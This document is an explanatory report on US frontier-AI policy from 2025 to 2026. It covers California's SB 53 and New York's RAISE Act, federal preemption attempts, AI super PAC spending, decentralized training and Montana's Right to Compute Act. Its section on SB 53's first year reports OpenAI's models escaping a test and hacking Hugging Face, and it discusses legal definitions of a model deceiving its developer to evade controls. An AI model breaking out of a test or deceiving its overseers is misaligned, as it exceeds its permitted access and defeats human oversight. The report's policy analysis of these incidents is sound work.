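Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project joined them, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The anti-monopoly left and the AI safety movement therefore remained allied. Open-source developers had much less reason to object than they had with SB 1047, because SB 53 did not restrict the release of model weights.

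Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, without the reservations it had expressed in its letters on SB 1047. The law closely resembles what the company had requested in 2024, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports, but it leaves out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had proposed.

OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. As with SB 1047, California's lobbying reports cannot show what OpenAI or any other company spent on the bill. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the law. The drafts are consistent with that claim, since protection for contractors was in the bill in July but had been removed by September. However, lobbying may not have been the reason, because Wiener also had to satisfy a governor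 who had already vetoed one of his bills.

### The first year in operation

RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the evidence on how these laws work comes from California, where SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53. Published frameworks are weak evidence that the law changed anything, because the legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. Better evidence would be a case where a company delayed a release, or tested a model more thoroughly, because its framework had become binding. An outsider would have trouble finding such a case, since companies may redact their documents to protect trade secrets and security.

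Incident reports are even harder to study. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, and California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing yearly anonymized summaries until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. Until then, the public cannot tell whether an absence of known reports means that no serious incidents occurred or that companies did not report them.

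One serious incident did become public in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The law's definitions make that unsurprising. Stolen weights or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be one that could injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody could easily fail to qualify.

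The June version of RAISE would probably have required a report within 72 hours. Its definition of a reportable incident covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of a developer's controls, when either gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. SB 1047's definition was very similar. After the hack, Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill, Pho reports.

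In California's defense, the working group had advised starting with a narrow list of incidents, so that trivial reports would not bury important ones, and widening it as evidence came in. But the law makes little provision for widening the list. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but not to the definition of an incident, and only the legislature can change these definitions.

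OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the hack that same month. The company therefore had reason to look cooperative, though it may also have learned from the incident. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California can thus investigate an AI company over an incident that SB 53 did not require it to report.

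*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says California needs better evaluation of models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. The judgment is well informed but not independent. Cuéllar, who had led the working group, contributed to the report and has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the office that receives the incident reports.

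### Whether disclosure is enough

Critics who want stronger rules say neither law can stop a dangerous release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that SB 53 sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. If the framework would block a profitable release, the company can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The working group warned of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real improvement.

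The working group answered that disclosure makes companies compete on safety, because customers, journalists and investors can see who is careless. That may work for ordinary faults, which customers notice and can punish, but it is less convincing for rare catastrophes, because a careless company may look as safe as a careful one until the disaster happens. The strongest argument for these laws is that they give officials evidence for writing better ones, but this depends on reports that describe near misses like the Hugging Face hack.

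Legislators have started to add the missing verification. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that also requires independent audits. In New York, Gounardes introduced one bill to require outside verification of compliance (New York State Senate (2026)) and another to have the new office set minimum standards for frameworks (LegiList's *S 10456* (2026)). Bonta and a California state senator have gone further by proposing "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

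### Whether the laws still favor large firms

The opposite complaint is that even these mild laws help the biggest companies. Wiener's office said that SB 53 turns the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. A competitor whose revenue passes $500 million must therefore set up safety procedures that those companies already have. But that competitor will already have paid for an enormous training run, so the paperwork is unlikely to put it out of business.

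Differences between the states are a better example of the problem. A developer active in California, New York and Illinois must report an incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two, file ownership details in New York, and pay for audits in Illinois. Such fixed costs are the greatest burden for a company just above the threshold. New York will also divide its office's costs among large developers in "pro rata shares", without specifying the basis for the shares. If six companies split a $12 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of the smallest company's revenue and a negligible share of Google's.

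The laws may also disappoint people who worry about concentrated power, because neither gives anyone outside the large companies more access to advanced AI. Wiener promoted CalCompute as free and low-cost computing for start-ups and academic researchers. Like SB 1047, SB 53 provides only for a consortium to design it, if the legislature funds the work. The consortium dissolves once it delivers its report, due by January 2027, and building the system would need another decision and much more money.

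## The attempt to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

In May 2025, while legislators in California and New York were still working on their bills, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. The idea of overriding state laws returned as an executive order, then as a draft law that offered federal safety rules in exchange. It also became the main goal of the richest AI super PAC network in the 2026 elections. Opponents of gatekeeping were divided over it. Investors who had fought SB 1047 wanted the federal government to override state laws, while right-wing populists who distrust the large AI companies helped save those laws.

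### A ban inside a budget bill

Republicans put the moratorium in the "One Big Beautiful Bill", President Trump's main tax and spending law, because budget reconciliation bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. However, the Byrd rule keeps provisions that have little to do with the budget out of reconciliation bills. A ban on state AI laws has no obvious effect on federal spending, so in June the Senate Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, tied it to grants for broadband networks. States that wanted the money would have to stop regulating AI. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, called the new funding a "fig leaf" to get past the Byrd rule. Senator Ed Markey noticed that the rewritten bill still contained the original ban, which may have been a drafting error.

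Tying the override to broadband funding backfired. The bill added only $500 million in new grants, which a state might have given up to keep its AI laws. But advocacy groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband program (Axios, 2025). If so, rural states would have had to choose between their AI laws and funding for internet access.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the loudest Republican critic, then agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for child-safety laws. She withdrew about a day later, after opponents argued that a loophole would still deprive Tennessee of its protections for children and artists. She told MeriTalk that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own rules on children's safety and privacy. She was objecting to preemption without replacing the state laws, and might have accepted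 it on other terms.

Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, sponsored the amendment that struck the moratorium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The vote came on 1 July, during a 27-hour session, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who liked the moratorium gained nothing by voting for it once the deal had collapsed. The rest of the bill passed 51 to 50, so its managers could not risk offending even a few Republicans. Preemption with no replacement had still come further than many of its supporters expected, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

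### Who defeated it

The populist right ran the noisiest campaign against the ban. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who heads the Article III Project, used Bannon's show to attack it as "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Davis told The Verge, in an article that TechYes reproduces, that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. The two men also promised to support Blackburn if she left the deal, and urged Trump's team to keep Trump out of the argument. Trump never commented specifically on the ban, although his commerce secretary supported it, according to Axios (2025). Davis had an interest in crediting his own side, and 3,000 people is not many for a national campaign. The offer to Blackburn may have mattered more, since her withdrawal ended the compromise.

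State officials wanted to keep their own powers, whatever they thought of AI. Transformer counted 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, who had asked Congress to drop the ban. Inside Privacy reported that 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had done the same. The Markup (2025) reported that Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who led the governors' letter, wrote "This is how you take on big tech!" after the vote.

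Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, told lawmakers that the ban would let AI companies sell dangerous products "with impunity", according to PBS. The president of the Teamsters union, Sean O'Brien, called the ban "a disaster for communities and working people", according to The Dallas Express. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized the proposal in the New York Times, and Transformer reported that Anthropic's lobbying had annoyed the White House. In Congress, the opponents included Elizabeth Warren on the left and Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right. Greene said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

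These groups could all support keeping the states' powers without agreeing on how states should use them. Some wanted strict safety laws, some only wanted to protect children, and some disliked any order from the federal government. About a week later, California state senator Scott Wiener used those powers to add disclosure requirements to SB 53.

### Why investors wanted it

Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for "Little Tech", the start-ups in which it invests, and argues for preemption on the ground that complying with state laws costs a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose that following one state's AI rules takes $50,000 of legal work a year. A company that sells in 20 states would pay $1 million a year, which could ruin a start-up with annual sales of $2 million but would hardly matter to Google. Meta makes a similar argument about a growing "patchwork" and, according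 to CIO Dive, cites more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Most such bills fail, however, as Curl and Rozenshtein found when they counted that year's bills.

The argument is reasonable for laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to a company with ten employees. It is much weaker for frontier safety laws. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, so overriding it would save a typical start-up nothing. The moratorium also had no size limit, so it would have exempted OpenAI and Google from state laws too. To protect small developers, Congress could have exempted only them. Bannon and Davis had some grounds for calling the ban a "clear giveaway to tech giants", as quoted by Axios.

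Both sides could say they opposed gatekeeping, but the investors were thinking of state regulators who might delay a product, while the populists were thinking of companies that nobody could restrain. Preemption also moves decisions from the states to the federal government, which ought to worry libertarians who fear a powerful central regulator, even when the federal government starts by leaving companies alone.

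### Preemption by executive order

House Republicans tried again in late 2025, through the annual defense bill, and failed. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws. States with laws on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money, the same threat Cruz had used. The order also called for the president's advisers to draft a proposal to Congress that would leave state child-safety laws alone, probably because concern about those laws had helped defeat the moratorium.

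The states continued to regulate AI. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later that month, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January. The administration's priorities changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials who had spent months trying to override state safety laws began to discuss testing models before release, and even licensing them.

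### The Great American AI Act

Two members of the House published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more oversight of AI and accepted preemption to get it.

The draft borrows its disclosure and incident-reporting duties, and its $500 million revenue threshold, from the state laws. It would go further than California or New York by requiring audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would become a regulator with $100 million a year in funding. CAISI would license independent auditors, and large developers would have to hire them. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the auditors would check twice a year whether a company had obeyed the law and whether its framework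 was good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. Only the auditors would need a license, so developers could release models without approval.

In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Development means what a company does before deployment, such as training a model, testing it and deciding whether it is ready. States could still enforce laws on how people use AI, as well as general laws against things like fraud. Trahan's office listed some of the affected laws, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft does not distinguish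 from preemption.

It was unclear how much else the draft would override. Some commentators thought it would override only the three frontier laws. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who works on catastrophic risk, doubts that a court would read it so narrowly. No existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no precedent to follow.

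Bullock nevertheless calls the draft the best federal framework proposed so far. Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who asks fewer questions may attract more customers. A federal agency could set minimum standards for auditors and revoke the licenses of lax ones. It could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which California cannot do; Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" document. But the draft is unclear about what happens when an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate, and it protects whistleblowers only if they report a violation of federal law. The draft also depends on a Commerce Department whose secretary had been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock concludes that Congress should pass something similar, with stronger powers and narrower preemption.

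The audit and disclosure rules would expire after three years, at the same time as the preemption. A later Congress could renew the preemption without the rules, which would leave something close to the 2025 moratorium.

Safety groups mostly opposed the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum and called this a "generational mistake". His group had begun running ads in Trahan's home state before the text came out. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its federal rules did not justify preempting state laws. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. By December 2026, Trahan had revised her bill. The revised bill and two rival proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

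### Who funded the campaigns

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, campaigns for a single, light federal framework that would override state laws. It copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it. A lead committee takes in most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and also has an arm for each party. Carson, who led one of the main campaigns against preemption in Congress, also runs Public First's Democratic arm, a super PAC that Anthropic's money helped to build. Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections.

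The table uses election filings that the writer Molly White compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The figures for Meta come from another tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal framework | Stronger safety rules | State politicians who favor the industry |
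| Raised | $80.8 million | $12.9 million | $65 million for the two largest |
| Spent on candidates | $37.6 million, to December 2026 | $23.3 million, to October 2026 | $1.9 million, to June 2026 |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, through a nonprofit; Dario Amodei and five colleagues, $3.2 million | Meta |

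Four people gave about 93 percent of what Leading the Future reported. In April 2026 the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Filings to that point add up to much less. The network reported $50.8 million for 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and the lead committee's own report to the FEC (2026) lists another $25.2 million for January to March. The rest may have been pledges or donations to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

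The filings also leave out some of what the money paid for. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules.

Public First's money is no easier to trace. The group appears to have spent far more than it raised, partly because committees report large ad purchases sooner than donations. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, although Anthropic has disclosed a $20 million contribution. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the contribution on elections. The restriction may have little effect, because the contribution can fund the nonprofit's other work and free up other money for campaigns.

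Meta announced its first committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, in September 2025 to fight state laws it considered badly written, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) describes a second one for California. Both had spent almost nothing by June 2026. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that smaller Meta committees worked on races in Texas and Illinois, and that one spent more than $1.2 million on the Texas state primaries. Keeping $65 million in reserve may influence legislators who don't want Meta to spend it against them, but campaign finance filings could not record that influence.

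### Alex Bores and the primaries

The largest fight of the year was over Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $13.2 million for him. Their combined spending was about two-fifths of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries that year. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

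Leading the Future's main target, Bores, lost to another supporter of safety rules, although more AI money had favored Bores than opposed him. The two candidates also differed in many ways unrelated to AI, and the filings cannot show why people voted as they did. Bores told The Intercept that he thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

Results elsewhere were no clearer. AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois Democratic primaries in March and mostly lost, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted safety rules as "far from silenced" by the time of the June primaries.

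### The midterms

AI super PACs avoided most of the close races that autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In the general elections, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. It spent about $5.2 million on her over the year, including $2.5 million that Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) attributes to Building the Future, a committee that appeared in October. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

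The table shows the outcomes of some other races in which AI groups spent money. Most of the amounts come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
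| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |

The Democrat won in South Carolina and in the first four races in this table, whichever AI group was involved. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats took control of Congress that night. Candidates backed by AI money may therefore have lost simply because they were Republicans. A win in Colorado also doesn't mean that Public First's $600,000 decided the race.

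Overall win rates are even less informative. Fairshake boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's general-election money also went mostly to safe seats. Claims that the spending failed need care too. White calculated that crypto and AI groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio contest.

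According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may have been right about elections, but donors can also want access to the winners, and a donation to a candidate in a safe seat may buy it. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

Voters were much clearer about data centers. Of 41 local ballot measures to restrict them, in ten states, 40 went against the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Supporters complained about electricity bills, pollution and the loss of local control. In Texas, Democrats attacked a tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Black environmental organizers had fought such projects for years before they became a national issue (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against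 Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). The measures came from places where opposition had already organized, so the results are weaker evidence of opinion in the country as a whole. The campaigners only partly belong to the anti-gatekeeping coalition. They distrust the same companies as open-source developers do, but they want to keep AI infrastructure out, while the developers want more people to have access to the technology. Blocking new data centers could even strengthen the companies that already own the most computing power.

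### Whether the populist alliance can last

The Guardrails Alliance, which spent money in North Carolina, is an attempt to make the 2025 partnership permanent on the left. It describes itself as a group for union members, parents, AI safety researchers and progressives, and says that AI "shouldn't be controlled by a handful of unaccountable billionaires". It cites a poll in which 69 percent of voters did not want AI development left to a small group of technology companies. Few people would say they wanted that, so the figure does not show support for any particular law.

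Safety advocates disagree about whether they should join such movements. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that they should, because researchers will never match the industry's money and need allies who can bring voters. People come to protests about jobs, children and surveillance, and McCoy blames these problems and the risk of losing control of AI on the same few investors and executives, whom nobody can hold to account. In February 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk.

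The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the safety movement would lose control of its agenda in a broad coalition. The coalition would collect demands from all its members, and legislators may first drop the least popular one, action on extinction risk. Extinction risk came last among the public's worries about AI in one 2025 poll. Leicht also fears for the movement's credibility. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April 2026, the campaign group PauseAI had to condemn the attack because the man police arrested had reportedly posted in its online chat.

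In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the researcher Cathy Rogers argues that climate campaigners work together despite their differences because they share the goal of slowing global warming. The groups worried about AI have no such shared goal. They also disagree about the facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, mentions data centers' water use as a subject on which safety advocates and other critics of AI talk past each other.

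The safety groups' funding is another source of tension with the populists. Public First depends on money from Anthropic, one of the companies that populists want to restrain. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch complains that some safety advocates treat certain AI companies as "good guys" when all the companies are in the same race. If Anthropic and the populists want different things from Congress, the safety groups that took Anthropic's money will be in an awkward position.

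So far the alliance has mostly had to oppose proposals, and it has done that well. The Great American AI Act came closer to testing its unity. Bullock expects that most safety groups, as well as child-safety advocates, would drop their opposition if the draft clearly replaced only the three frontier laws. Governors who care about states' rights would have less reason to accept that bargain, and towns that want to stop data centers would gain nothing from it.

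The alliance looks fairly durable against a broad ban on state laws, because each member would lose something it values. It looks weaker as a coalition for a strong federal regulator, which many safety advocates want but which much of the populist right would see as another elite institution. Josh Hawley, an important exception, opposed the moratorium in 2025 but had proposed a federal body to license advanced AI two years earlier.

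## Decentralized AI and right-to-compute laws

Some opponents of gatekeeping don't expect any state or federal regulator to prevent a few people or companies from controlling AI. Builders of decentralized systems, who took much of their outlook from the cypherpunks, want to design the technology so that nobody can control it alone. A separate group, mostly conservative legislators and think tanks, wants "right-to-compute" laws, which make it harder for governments to restrict computing. Both groups talk about freedom, but the builders also worry about companies, which these laws don't restrain.

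### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out the best-known version of the technical approach in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shared much of the enthusiasm for faster technological progress in a manifesto Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier, but thought that AI could kill everyone or help a tiny elite rule permanently. He also distrusted plans to prevent this by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power". His alternative, d/acc (defensive or decentralized acceleration), is to speed up the technologies that help people protect themselves without relying on a central authority.

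Buterin wants to defend against pandemics with better air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection and open-source vaccines. He wants to defend against hackers with secure chips, hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove facts such as their citizenship without revealing who they are. He favors countering deception with prediction markets and tools like Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts when users across the political spectrum approve them. He reasons that people who can easily defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector, and cites mountainous Switzerland as an example. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First created a program inspired by his essay.

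Building such defenses takes time. Buterin gave smog and the ozone hole as examples of technological damage that people had repaired, but those repairs took decades, and people might not have decades to repair the damage from an AI disaster. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he called this the most compelling criticism of his first essay and named two kinds of restriction he could accept.

He would start with liability, mainly for people who use AI but also for companies that offer or develop it, since many users could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. He also suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and causes a catastrophe. This would give every hospital and power company a reason to improve its security, but it would also make the victims of a hack pay for the damage the attacker caused.

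If liability was not enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause", a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. New industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, would need a chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, each from a different international body. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signers could not shut down one company or country and spare another. Exempting armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster, would also be difficult.

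This scheme prevents favoritism but has gatekeepers. All three bodies must sign, so any one of them could stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing. The effect also depends on the size of the cut. At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, and the largest data centers held about 300,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A 99 percent cut would have left the whole world with roughly half of one such data center, and a 90 percent cut with about five. Chips already in use would lack the lock, so the pause would work only after owners had replaced most of them.

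Buterin has since become more willing to slow AI down. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2025) reported that in December 2025 he responded to Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centers by saying governments should build the pause button instead. By November 2026 he backed slowing the race to build data centers, according to Francis's *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026).

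A month later Buterin attacked "Plan C", an idea from the writer Scott Alexander. As EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes it, a safety-minded company would gain a decisive lead, halt its rivals worldwide, make its AI safe in private and then share the benefits. Buterin replied that if several companies tried this, each would treat the others as a danger and race harder. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he suggested physically splitting a model's weights among several countries so that no organization held the full set. He also sympathizes with companies that publish their weights, but the two ideas are hard to combine for the same model, since splitting the weights achieves nothing once anyone can download them.

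### Training a model over the internet

Other decentralists want to change who can build a model. During training, each group of chips works through a batch of text, calculates how the weights should change and shares the result with the other groups. In a data center this happens several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

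Researchers have found several ways to send less data. Participants can train separately for hundreds of steps before they compare results, or round off the numbers they send. They can also divide the model so each computer holds only part of it. These methods reduce quality somewhat. In one set of experiments, going from one participant to eight reduced quality about as much as losing a third of the computing power. Epoch AI extrapolates that a network of 10,000 participants might need six times as much computing as a data center to get the same result.

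Several start-ups have trained models with such methods, and some firms in the field signed the open letter defending open-weight models in summer 2026. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and took about 6 × 10^22 operations to train. Nous Research built a network called Psyche and a 40-billion-weight model called Consilience. The Bittensor network pays contributors in its own crypto token, TAO. Covenant AI built a training project called Templar on Bittensor. Templar was the largest active network that Epoch AI found, and it was working on a 72-billion-weight model at the end of 2025.

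These projects were still far behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized training runs completed by then took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train xAI's Grok 4. Templar's network managed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second, compared with about 3 × 10^20 for a leading data center. At those speeds, Templar would take three and a half years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, while the data center would take about four days.

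The gap has been closing, because decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs only about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that will happen this decade, because the networks would have to attract an enormous number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins and is the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have trained a GPT-4-scale model in 100 days. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to build a data center for frontier training, but they expect a return. AI projects that pay in tokens also need to keep contributors interested, and AI tokens lost 29.7 percent of their value in the 30 days before Francis's report.

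### Rules that assume large data centers

President Biden's reporting rule for computing clusters and the customer checks in SB 1047 were both based on the assumption that frontier training happens in a few large data centers, which are easy to detect, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this assumption will hold for frontier training until about 2030. It is already weaker for smaller models, and Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models such rules can cover.

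The limit will matter more as training gets cheaper. Buterin guesses that in five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now. Rules for data centers therefore mostly provide a delay, and its value depends on whether anyone uses it to build defenses. Regulators could also target developers, because someone still has to write a network's software, choose the training data and publish the result. In the current projects, companies do this openly.

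A single company can control decentralized training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread one training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart to find enough electricity. Using many sites would not make the company less powerful or much harder to regulate.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana was the first state to pass a right-to-compute law. Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced it in January 2025, and it became law on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) lets state and local governments restrict private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The term covers hardware,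 software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and almost anything else that handles information.

This test is close to strict scrutiny, the standard that Paradis wants courts to apply to limits on language models. The government's interest must be "of the highest order", and the restriction must be the least restrictive way to protect it. Suppose a Montana agency required a permit to train any model above a certain size. The agency could plausibly argue that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest. It would also have to show that a narrower rule, such as safety tests for models with dangerous biological skills, would not work. The act names four interests that qualify, including action against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances caused by data centers, but it allows others.

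Montana's right-to-compute act is less powerful than its name implies. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can amend it or pass an AI law that overrides it. It will probably matter most against cities, counties and agencies. The legislature also declared that Montana's constitution already contains the right. That would bind later legislatures only if the courts agreed. The act does not affect federal law, so it could not block a federal licensing system. It also does not restrain companies, so Anthropic can still cut off a customer in Montana. The owner of an enormous data center appears to get the same protection as a hobbyist with a home server.

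Zolnikov's bill originally had a serious safety provision for critical infrastructure. The table compares the bill the Montana Legislature first considered with the law it passed.

| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Interests that can justify a restriction | Public health or safety | Any compelling interest |
| Fees count as restrictions | Yes | No |
| Infrastructure rules cover | Any AI system in control | "Critical" AI systems, with exceptions |
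| Ability to disable the AI and return to human control | Required | Not required |
| Risk policy | Tested, reviewed every year, with a fallback plan | Written after the system is in use |

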